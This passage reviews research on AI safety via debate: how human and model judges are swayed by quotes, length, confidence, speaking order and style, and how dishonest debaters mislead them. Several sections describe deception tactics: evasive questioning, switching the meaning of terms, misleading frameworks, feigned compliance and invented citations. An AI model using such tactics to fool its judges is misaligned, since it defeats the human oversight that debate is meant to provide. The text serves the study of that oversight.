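The pattern in that consultancy was common. On average, a human consultant revealed 402 characters of new quotes in each round, while two human debaters together revealed 362. Quotes made up about 40% of what consultants wrote and 27% of what debaters wrote. Consultancies also lasted longer, at 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7, so judges saw 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, but they still made more mistakes in consultancies.

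Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more than debaters because judges have no reason to trust their claims without quotes. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so it needs less quotation. A dishonest consultant also chooses which passages the judge sees, and can quote many while leaving out the one that matters.

These figures show that judges can see more verified text under one protocol than another and still do worse. They don't show whether the side that quotes more in a given debate is usually the honest one, because that would require separate counts for honest and dishonest debaters.

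The participants also met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. By then they were experienced with debates between people, so most of their advice concerned consultancies and GPT-4. They warned judges not to believe a debater just for engaging with them. They also told dishonest consultants that acting compliant can be useful, especially if the judge grows suspicious, which explains the warning to judges. Everyone was advised to hide their frustration and to answer even unimportant questions. If both sides follow this advice, judges can't use helpfulness or good temper to tell them apart.

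The judges' advice to watch for GPT-4 arguments with few or irrelevant quotes fits how that model argued. In debates, it revealed only 127 characters of new quotes per round, for both sides combined, and 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was an honest one. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies expose a dishonest consultant, while doubts about an honest one may never go away. Human consultants lied better, deceiving judges in 40% of the consultancies in which they argued for the wrong answer. The averages for quotes do not separate honest GPT-4 speeches from dishonest ones, so the advice remains the judges' impression of one model from 2023.

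The platform hid how long each debater took to write, because judging by the delay would have raised judges' accuracy without showing that debate works. It also hid the debaters' identities until everyone had filled in a feedback form, so that judges couldn't rely on a debater's reputation.

### Evasion in debates about physics

Earlier debates about physics went less well. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on short, counterintuitive problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They did not measure any cues, but they describe how dishonest debaters got away with bad arguments in free-form text, even when the judges were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate.

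Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, pretended not to understand questions, and steered the debate away from their weak points. In one case, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what that meant, then asked a new question. This can look to a judge like a reasonable request for clarification. Judges also struggled to track which objections a debater had answered.

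The researchers also noticed that a debater could gain an advantage by choosing how to break the problem down. A dishonest debater might choose a misleading framework and then make only true statements within it. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest side built a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it than when the roles were reversed.

A judge can't simply penalise vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too. Suppose the dishonest debater says that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't mean the water overflows. The dishonest debater can switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks.

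Barnes and Christiano's team proposed cross-examination as a remedy, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from there to the overflow. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater can show them to the judge. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team approximated this by replaying the debate from the earlier point.

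The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and to vote against anyone they caught lying or misleading them. Barnes and colleagues considered this easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases, where a polished manner might help most. But the rule would have led judges to vote against the honest debater in "Jupiter's Joke", who made a false statement by mistake.

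### Length and detail in written arguments

Evidence about length comes from a simpler experiment with written arguments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Fourteen hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge in an initial group chose a right answer they had argued for, and 50 cents for a wrong one. In the main experiment, 194 online workers chose between the two answers with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the selected passages, or with both the passages and the arguments. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

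The workers showed a slight verbosity bias. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of workers choosing its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, relative to the share who chose it from the story alone. Arguments for right answers were not significantly longer or shorter than arguments for wrong ones, so length was of little or no use for identifying the right answer. However, the writers chose how long to make their arguments, and some longer ones may have persuaded people by their content.

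Each additional passage for an answer raised the share of workers who chose it by 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments, and by 2.8 points when they did not. This may not be a bias, since an extra passage can contain extra evidence. Parrish and colleagues also looked for words that marked successful or correct arguments and found no clear pattern.

Some workers reacted to the risk of deception by ignoring the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had disregarded the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through. Their mistrust made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Workers who reported reading the passages did better than those who did not.

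A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals. Its judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 pilot judges, and they had up to five minutes for each decision. Under the original payment scheme, the judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages. The difference was not statistically significant.

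In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they had picked the option with the more detailed answers. Parrish and colleagues call this pattern potentially misleading, though they did not measure how often the more detailed side was right. Many judges also said they used the passages more to rule out an answer than to support one.

Judges in both experiments had less reason to depend on the debaters than Michael and colleagues' judges did. They could look through the story themselves, and they could not question the writers or ask for another round. A writer who made a false claim therefore risked at most one rebuttal, and none in the first experiment. In Michael and colleagues' debates, another round was always possible, so a debater might have to defend any claim.

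The quality of the writing didn't help judges much either. Members of Parrish's team read four of the stories and rated the arguments from 1 to 10 by how close each came to the best available case. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. When a question had a plain factual answer, writers defending the right answer tended to rely on key passages, while those defending a wrong one sometimes took facts out of context or lied. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, and some raters thought either answer could be defended.

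## Quotes, length and confidence in debates between language models

Language models can debate the same questions hundreds of times, so researchers can count features of their speeches at a scale rarely possible with human debaters. Khan and colleagues published the fullest set of these counts in 2024. They used models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so the counts describe how an earlier generation argued and judged.

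In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, debated 47 questions about science-fiction stories. For each speech, the debater wrote 16 candidates, and a copy of the model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and GPT-4-Turbo judges in 76%. Without a debate to read, humans were right 60% of the time and the model 48%. A model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%.

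Debate does not always make newer model judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, which used scientific topics and no hidden text, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

### What stronger debaters did differently

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. Some versions chose the best of several candidate speeches, and others revised a draft after reading criticism of it. Each debater argued both answers to every question. A GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the winners, and the results gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

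1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The team then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on 400 questions and measured their speeches.

| Feature | Pattern across debaters |
|---|---|
| Verified quotes | Stronger versions of the same model used more |
| Unverified quotes | GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, had a notably low share |
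| Invented quotes (over seven words, with no match in the story) | GPT-4-Turbo used fewer than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Repeated quotes | Weaker debaters repeated themselves more |
| Length of quotes | Stronger debaters preferred longer verified passages |
| Length of speeches | GPT-4-Turbo kept close to the 100-word target; versions that revised their drafts wrote more |

The number of quotes does not by itself explain who won. Claude models quoted most often, though in shorter pieces, and the top GPT-4-Turbo versions outranked them. Longer speeches did not guarantee success either, since debaters that revised a draft gave longer speeches but were less persuasive than those that chose among candidate speeches. However, a filter kept most speeches between 70 and 150 words, so length had little room to matter.

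These averages combine honest and dishonest speeches, so they cannot show how well any feature predicts who is right. The only link between quotes and accuracy is indirect. Judges were more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater argued, and highly rated debaters used more verified quotes. For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time when two copies of a strong model use six quotes each, and 65% of the time when two copies of a weak model use three each. Judges would then be more accurate in debates with more quotes, but counting quotes would not help them decide any one debate, because both sides would have the same number.

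The correlation also doesn't establish the cause. A stronger model may quote more, choose better passages and reason better, so adding quotes to a weak model's speeches might have no effect. Khan and colleagues also used a copy of the judge's model to choose among candidate speeches, so the chosen ones may contain more quotes because the judge favors quotes, because quotes carry evidence, or both. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one feature and keep the rest the same.

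The ratings may not apply to human judges, either. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. By the rating formula, the first should beat the second in 69% of debates. But the human judges had very similar results with both, which suggested to the team that people and models find different things persuasive.

### Quotes with and without argument

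Khan and colleagues tested the quote system by varying only whether debaters used verified quotes, free argument, or both, as they usually did. The debaters and the judge were all GPT-4-Turbo. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, much less accurate with both, and least accurate with argument alone. The ranking was the same in consultancy.

Quotes alone favour the honest side because the story usually contains better evidence for the true answer. In the imaginary dispute over why a starship's captain turned back, a dishonest debater limited to quotes can only show a line in which a patrol appears. If free argument is allowed, the debater can add that the captain saw the patrol and feared it, even if nothing in the story supports this. Khan and colleagues kept the mix of quotes and free argument for their main experiments because people find it more natural to read. They expect debate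 to work only where debaters can point to something verifiable, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent an alternative story.

This experiment supports the claim that allowing free argument made the judge less accurate, at least for one model judge. It does not show that a speech with four quotes deserves more trust than a speech with two. The honest side benefited from having more relevant passages to choose from.

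In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, two candidate speeches each had two quotes, but the quotes differed in relevance. The debater had to argue that a narrator did not regard Gorb, a man posing as an alien, as a hero. One speech quoted the narrator refusing to be cheated and curtly saying goodbye to Gorb. The other quoted him rejecting the trick but admitting that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness. The model that chose between the speeches evaluated each against a stand-in opponent who only claimed to be right. It gave the debater's answer a 99.98% chance of being correct after the first speech and 95.3% after the second. The wording around the quotes also differed, so the choice of quotes may explain only part of the gap.

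Labelling a quote as verified can influence a judge separately from the quote's words. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified. Under their early instructions, the model judge accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, the judge followed the labels even when they were wrong, so its accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes lost their label and low when the honest debater's did.

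The label guarantees little, because the software ignores punctuation and capital letters when it compares a quote with the story. A debater could therefore turn a character's question into a statement and still get the passage verified.

Later work by Google DeepMind fits the idea that much of the benefit of these debates comes from verified text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine tasks. In the three where debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering alone. In the other six, debate gave little or no benefit to judges weaker than the debaters. But quoting isn't the only difference between the tasks, since a judge who sees everything the debaters see can rely more on its own knowledge.

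### Where human judges went wrong

Human judges gave 953 verdicts in Khan and colleagues' final experiment, and 161 were wrong. The researchers read the debate or consultancy behind each wrong verdict, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. A verdict could have several causes, as in Michael and colleagues' analysis of debates between people. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 57 wrongly judged debates.

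| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Honest debater chose poor quotes | 38 (67%) |
| Honest debater did not respond adequately to its opponent | 15 (26%) |
| Quotes could not easily demonstrate the right answer | 15 (26%) |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 14 (25%) |
| Right answer required large inferences from the text | 8 (14%) |
| Debate was hard to follow | 5 (9%) |
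| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3 (5%) |
| Honest debater ignored the judge's question | 3 (5%) |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 2 (4%) |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 1 (2%) |

The main problem was again the choice of evidence. Honest debaters often failed to quote a passage in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved an opponent's claim. They also wasted space by repeating quotes from earlier rounds. Adding more quotes of the same quality would not have fixed either problem.

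In a survey during the earlier trials, 13 of 16 judges said that they relied mostly on quotes. Their answers do not show whether they read the quotes closely or were reassured by seeing several of them. Khan and colleagues' list of causes of judges' mistakes does not help here, because it has no category for style, confidence or any other cue. A judge who fell for a confident tone would appear under another heading, such as missing key evidence. Michael and colleagues did have categories for such cues and found a few cases.

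Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in this study. For debates where judges could not ask questions, Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the debated questions, and judges were right on 94% of them. This may not hold when someone designs a debate to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where experimenters manipulated debates to exploit particular biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

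### Length and order

Model judges in Khan and colleagues' study showed a verbosity bias. In a separate tournament, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per speech, and ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge rose with length. Every debater argued both answers to each of 291 questions, so long speeches supported right and wrong answers equally often, and their length could not help the judge identify the honest side.

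Longer speeches can hold more evidence, but Khan and colleagues concluded that their model judges favoured them even when the quality was lower. In early trials, before the team set strict word limits, revised drafts also won more often, and they were often much longer.

They have less evidence about how length affects human judges. Nine of the 16 judges in the survey found longer arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference. The team also tested speeches of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human judges. In debates where judges asked no questions, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the team's trials with GPT-4 models. But both debaters in a trial had the same word limit, so these figures do not show whether people would favour the longer of two speeches.

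Some model judges also changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of answers A and B but kept the arguments the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most, while people reading debates showed little sign of it. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when a swap changed its verdict, but in some cases it was more than 98% confident in both verdicts.

Khan and colleagues dealt with this order effect by having models judge every debate twice, once in each order. A judge that always picked answer A would then score 50%, however the correct answers were arranged. This measures accuracy fairly but does not make any single verdict more reliable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that model judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debates than in the other formats tested. It also reports that randomising the order worked about as well as judging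 twice, with half as many judgements.

A different advantage arises when one debater can read the other's latest speech before replying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in which both sides write at once with debates in which they take turns. Four models argued 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they took turns, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than half. If speaking order had no effect, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290, and more than 162 only about one time in 50. The second speaker gets one more chance to attack, and the first speaker can't answer the last speech.

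The researchers could not check this by reversing the order of the speeches, because each reply depended on what came before. Instead, they had each model open some of the debates. Because of this result, they avoided turn-taking altogether in their 2026 study.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats. This is compatible with a strong preference for the second speaker, which can decide individual debates without changing average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest side speaks second and 70% when it speaks first. If both orders are equally common, the judge is right 75% of the time overall, the same as a judge whose accuracy is 75% in either order.

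### Both sides expect to win

Confidence would help a judge if honest debaters were surer of their case than dishonest ones. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how confident models were of winning. Ten models argued six policy motions in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. It made the first bet before seeing its opponent's case.

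The average bet rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then to 83.3%. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100%, but their final bets added up to about 167% on average. Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with identical copies of each model, which should each have an even chance of winning.

| Opponents | First bet | Final bet | Debates where both sides ended at 75% or more |
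|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

If a judge could see these bets and took 75% or more as a sign of honesty, the sign would not distinguish the two sides in 61.7% of the debates between different models, because both bet at least that much. The size of the gap might still be informative, since a debater at 95% could be right more often than an opponent at 80%. This experiment cannot test that because policy motions have no agreed answer. A panel of AI judges voted on the debates, but Prasad and Nguyen did not rely on its verdicts. The panel was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates and chose the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time.

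People are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Models became less overconfident when told to consider why their opponent might win, and their average bet rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate.

These bets are private estimates and do not measure tone, since a debater who expects to lose can still write forcefully. The bets also may not match the debater's reasoning. When identical copies mentioned a number in their private notes, it disagreed with the bet in 17.6% of cases, and in 20.4% when the opponent could see the bet. If a judge asked debaters for a percentage, the numbers would tend to be high on both sides, and some would not reflect the debater's reasoning.

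### Arguing for what a model believes

Even if debaters express equal confidence, a model might argue less well for something it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking the four models for their views on 300 questions, several times and in different wording. They kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. The models then argued both for and against their own views.

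All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for positions they held. The same was true in consultancy, where they had no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. In debates where both sides wrote at once, the judge picked the same position in about 85% of repeated trials on a question, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shares most of the debaters' moral views, a model defending its belief will often be defending what the judge already thinks. Having each model argue both sides would not fix this, because the side a model believes would still often be the side the judge favors. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part.

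A judge needs to know whether a debater's beliefs show in its speeches. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare speeches that the same debater had written for and against its own view, without telling GPT-5-chat which were which. It rated the speeches against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also judged them slightly more combative, choosing the sincere speech about 54% of the time when asked which one attacked the opponent less.

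A judge who treated clarity and plentiful evidence as signs of sincerity would therefore tend to choose the wrong speech. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but they leave open whether the explanation applies to models. Sincerity is also not the same as being right, and these questions had no agreed answers. The results might differ in a hidden-story debate, where a model that has read the text will more often believe the correct answer.

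### Debaters who give up

Khan and colleagues found a clear sign of dishonesty and worked to remove it. Models assigned the wrong answer often abandoned it, even after instructions never to concede, while models assigned the right answer did so much less often. Abandoning an answer goes further than granting an opponent a small point, and a judge who noticed it would usually be right to vote for the other side.

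Small changes in wording could make concessions more common. One rewording of the instructions for consultants led to concessions on an extra 3% of all questions. Debaters also conceded more often when their drafts were criticised, because those defending a falsehood sometimes received advice they could not follow. Dishonest debaters were more likely to mention this criticism in their speeches, though the judge was not supposed to know about it. The researchers discarded speeches that contained the word "critique".

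Khan and colleagues also tried giving the dishonest debater separate instructions with tips on deception. Judges became more accurate, but usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. If a debater always confessed, its judge would always be right, but this wouldn't show that debate works, and it wouldn't help on questions where the debater didn't know the answer. They therefore judged their instructions by how often debaters won across both right and wrong answers, since a debater that confesses loses whenever it has the wrong one.

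Khan and colleagues attribute debaters' concessions to training on human ratings, which encourages models to be honest. They chose questions about a story hidden from the judge partly because a long story offers enough plausible evidence for a wrong answer that models seldom concede. In mathematics and general-knowledge tests, where it is harder to build a convincing case for a wrong answer, rewriting the instructions did not eliminate the concessions. Khan and colleagues expected models trained only to be helpful to debate better on such questions. If so, a judge could no longer rely on the dishonest debater to concede.

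## Experiments that change a debater's style and keep the evidence fixed

An experimenter can separate the effect of a debater's style from the effect of the evidence by rewriting one side's speeches in a new style, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the verdicts on the two versions.

The effect of a style on judges' accuracy depends on which side the experimenter rewrites. Suppose judges are right in 60% of the original debates, and a new style raises either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Accuracy rises to 70% when the honest side has the style and drops to 50% when the dishonest side has it. The average is still 60%, and the style's effect is half of the 20-point gap between the two figures. An experimenter who rewrote only the dishonest side, and had no verdicts on the original debates, would see 50% accuracy and could not tell whether the style or the difficulty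 of the questions was responsible.

Rewriting each side in turn also makes the style appear equally often on the right and wrong sides, so it cannot help a judge tell which side is right. The experiment therefore measures how much judges rely on the style, but does not measure whether relying on it would help them when debaters choose their own style.

### Detective debates in four styles

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University applied this design to human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each debater presented selected facts, made an accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. Debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

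A model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, leaving the other side's words unchanged.

- Verbosity: the debater adds a second supporting reason, with its own facts and explanation.
- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and asks whether the opponent's evidence outweighs it.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms, for instance by calling a discrepancy in someone's account a "localized temporal inconsistency".
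- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, two for each style on each side, for a total of 68 debates. The 369 participants, recruited online, each judged one debate without seeing the story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded another 29 people who read implausibly fast and two who could not say what the story was about.

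The styles shifted verdicts towards the debater who used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose that debater in 59% of the altered debates. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit used the style, and 43% when the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it. Overall, judges were right in about 51% of debates, close to guessing, whether or not a debater's style had been altered.

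The last column of the table gives the same measure for six language models that judged the same debates. It is calculated from the verdicts Liu and colleagues published.

| Style | Shift among people (points) | 95% interval | Shift among six models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 26 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 27 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 24 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24 |
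| All four | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 25 |

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on people by itself. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates in each style, too few to show whether one style works better than another. The verbosity figure also reflects more than length, because the wordier side gave an extra reason, and judges swayed by that reason may be responding sensibly to more evidence.

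People moved only about a third as far as the models did, but the models' figures are inflated because Liu and colleagues used these same models to screen the debates. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched towards the altered side and none switched away from it, and otherwise had it rewritten. The models also differed greatly from one another. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of the 32 debates where the altered style favoured the side it had rejected in the unaltered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had 32 such debates and switched in only four. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare human and model judges but dropped the analysis.

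The screening kept only speeches that had already worked on at least one model, so an average wordy or jargon-filled speech might have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But a debater trying to win would also discard drafts that failed, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

Another reason for doubt is that the styles seem to have helped only second speakers, whereas the statistical model assumes that they help both sides equally. In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker had one of the styles and 50% when the second speaker did. However, only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the true figure for those could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%.

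### Speaking order and judges' reasons

Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the gap was wider (75% and 32%). This difference is larger than any the four styles produced, but speaking order may not be the cause.

The debater who accused the real culprit always spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and always second in the other two stories, so comparing the two speaking orders means comparing two pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, the two easiest would both be in the first pair by chance one time in six. The significance test treats each judge as independent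 and does not account for this possibility.

Some evidence suggests that the stories were equally hard. On the website that published them, readers of the full text voted on each suspect's guilt. Of the guilty votes for either the culprit or the innocent rival, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories, and 58% and 86% in the second. The first pair was not easier for the six models either. When they judged the unaltered debates, they named the culprit in five of 12 verdicts on the first pair and eight of 12 on the second. People may therefore really have favoured the first speaker, though a debate can be easier or harder than the story behind it. Carro and colleagues' model judge favoured the second speaker.

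The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Judges were slightly more likely to choose the side with the altered style when they were more confident, with the odds rising by 19% for each point on a seven-point confidence scale. Experience of judging debates did not clearly make them less susceptible to the style changes.

Judges who based their explanation on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the others. Nearly all of this advantage came from "The Diamond Necklace", in which the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. In that story's debates, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the judges who were wrong had focused on the large pockets of an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow. In "Our Quarterback Is Missing", judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse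 than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the styles, as they still sided with the altered debater in 31 of 45 altered debates.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may have resisted the style because they noticed it, or called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Spotting the altered side did not make them more accurate. That is to be expected, since the altered side was right half the time and discounting its style would hurt as often as it helped. In unaltered debates, 49% of people still reported bias, compared with 55% in altered ones.

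### Hedged and confident wording

None of the four styles made a debater sound more or less confident. The largest controlled test of that cue comes from scientific reviewing. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in two versions, one confident and one hedged with words such as "appears" and "tend to". Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

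| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

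A small change in score can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Nearly all the models favoured confident wording, whether the conference had accepted or rejected the paper. Rewriting the papers to sound like native or non-native English speakers made little difference, so the models were not reacting to just any change of style.

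The models penalised hedging more than they rewarded certainty. All six scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The rewriting could explain some of this difference, because it added far more hedges to one version than emphatic words to the other. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested hedges and emphatic words separately on three models. Adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its score with all three, while removing emphatic words had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If model judges treat debates the same way, an honest debater who admits uncertainty may lose more than a dishonest one gains by sounding certain.

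A hedge can also change what a sentence claims. "Seeking to preserve" the content of a paper is a weaker claim than "preserving" it, and a reviewer may reasonably give the method less credit. On an automatic check of factual consistency, where 1 is a perfect score, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. The reviewers also had no opponent to point out that two versions made the same case.

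*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to debate, because its judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. The experimenters added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to each answer in turn. The models are now old, but the design measures cue use directly. GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time when neither answer was hedged, 96.2% when the wrong answer was, and 88.3% when the right one was. Cue use, calculated as half the gap between the last two figures, was about 4 points. The much smaller Llama-3-8B was right 94.1% of the time when the wrong answer was hedged and 46.8% when the right one was, so its cue use was about 24 points.

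Phrases such as "very confidently" did not help either. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 90.9% when the right answer included such a phrase and the wrong answer was stated plainly. Explicitly declaring certainty made these judges less likely to pick an answer, so confident wording in the reviewing experiment may have helped mainly because it left out hedges.

The same experimenters asked nine people to mark answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. The nine were 87.3% accurate on both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. GPT-4o was much more sensitive to tone on the same kind of task. Hedging reduced its accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7% on correct answers written by GPT-4. We can learn little about debate judges from the human results, however, because people with a reference answer don't need to rely on tone. Mock juries provide better evidence of how people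 respond to a confident speaker.

Two other experiments found similar effects in models. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven open models all scored confident answers to job-interview questions above hedged ones. The gap was largest for one of the bigger models, Llama-3.3-70B, which gave confident answers an average of 3.74 and hedged ones 2.44. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive wording moved models' verdicts towards the altered answer by 4 to 11 points under an ordinary judging prompt. The shift varied with the prompt, from almost nothing under one to 14 points under another.

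Wording seems to matter less when the judge already knows the answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. The wrong answer was always assertive and the right one always hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and the two smaller models did so more than 92% of the time. A reviewer of a new paper doesn't already know the answer, and neither does a debate judge who cannot read the story. The two experiments differ in other ways, so knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

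### Length and borrowed authority

Yin and colleagues tested several other cues on the same three models. To test authority, they added scholarly language and invented citations, such as a study by a Dr Smith at MIT, to the wrong answers and left the right answers plain. To test formatting, they added equations and headings to the wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They also reused an existing set of mathematics questions designed to mislead judges who favour longer answers.

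| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 78.8% right | 71.2% right | 51.0% right |
| Assertive wording | 99.0% right | 92.4% right | 92.8% right |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% right | 95.2% right | 91.2% right |
| Greater length | 94.0% right | 95.0% right | 76.4% right |

The authority cue did the most damage, but the table does not show how much. In the tests of authority, wording and formatting, the cue was always on the wrong side, and Yin and colleagues do not report how the models did on the same questions without it. The invented citations lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 39 points if it would otherwise have been right 90% of the time, but by only nine points if it would have been right 60% of the time.

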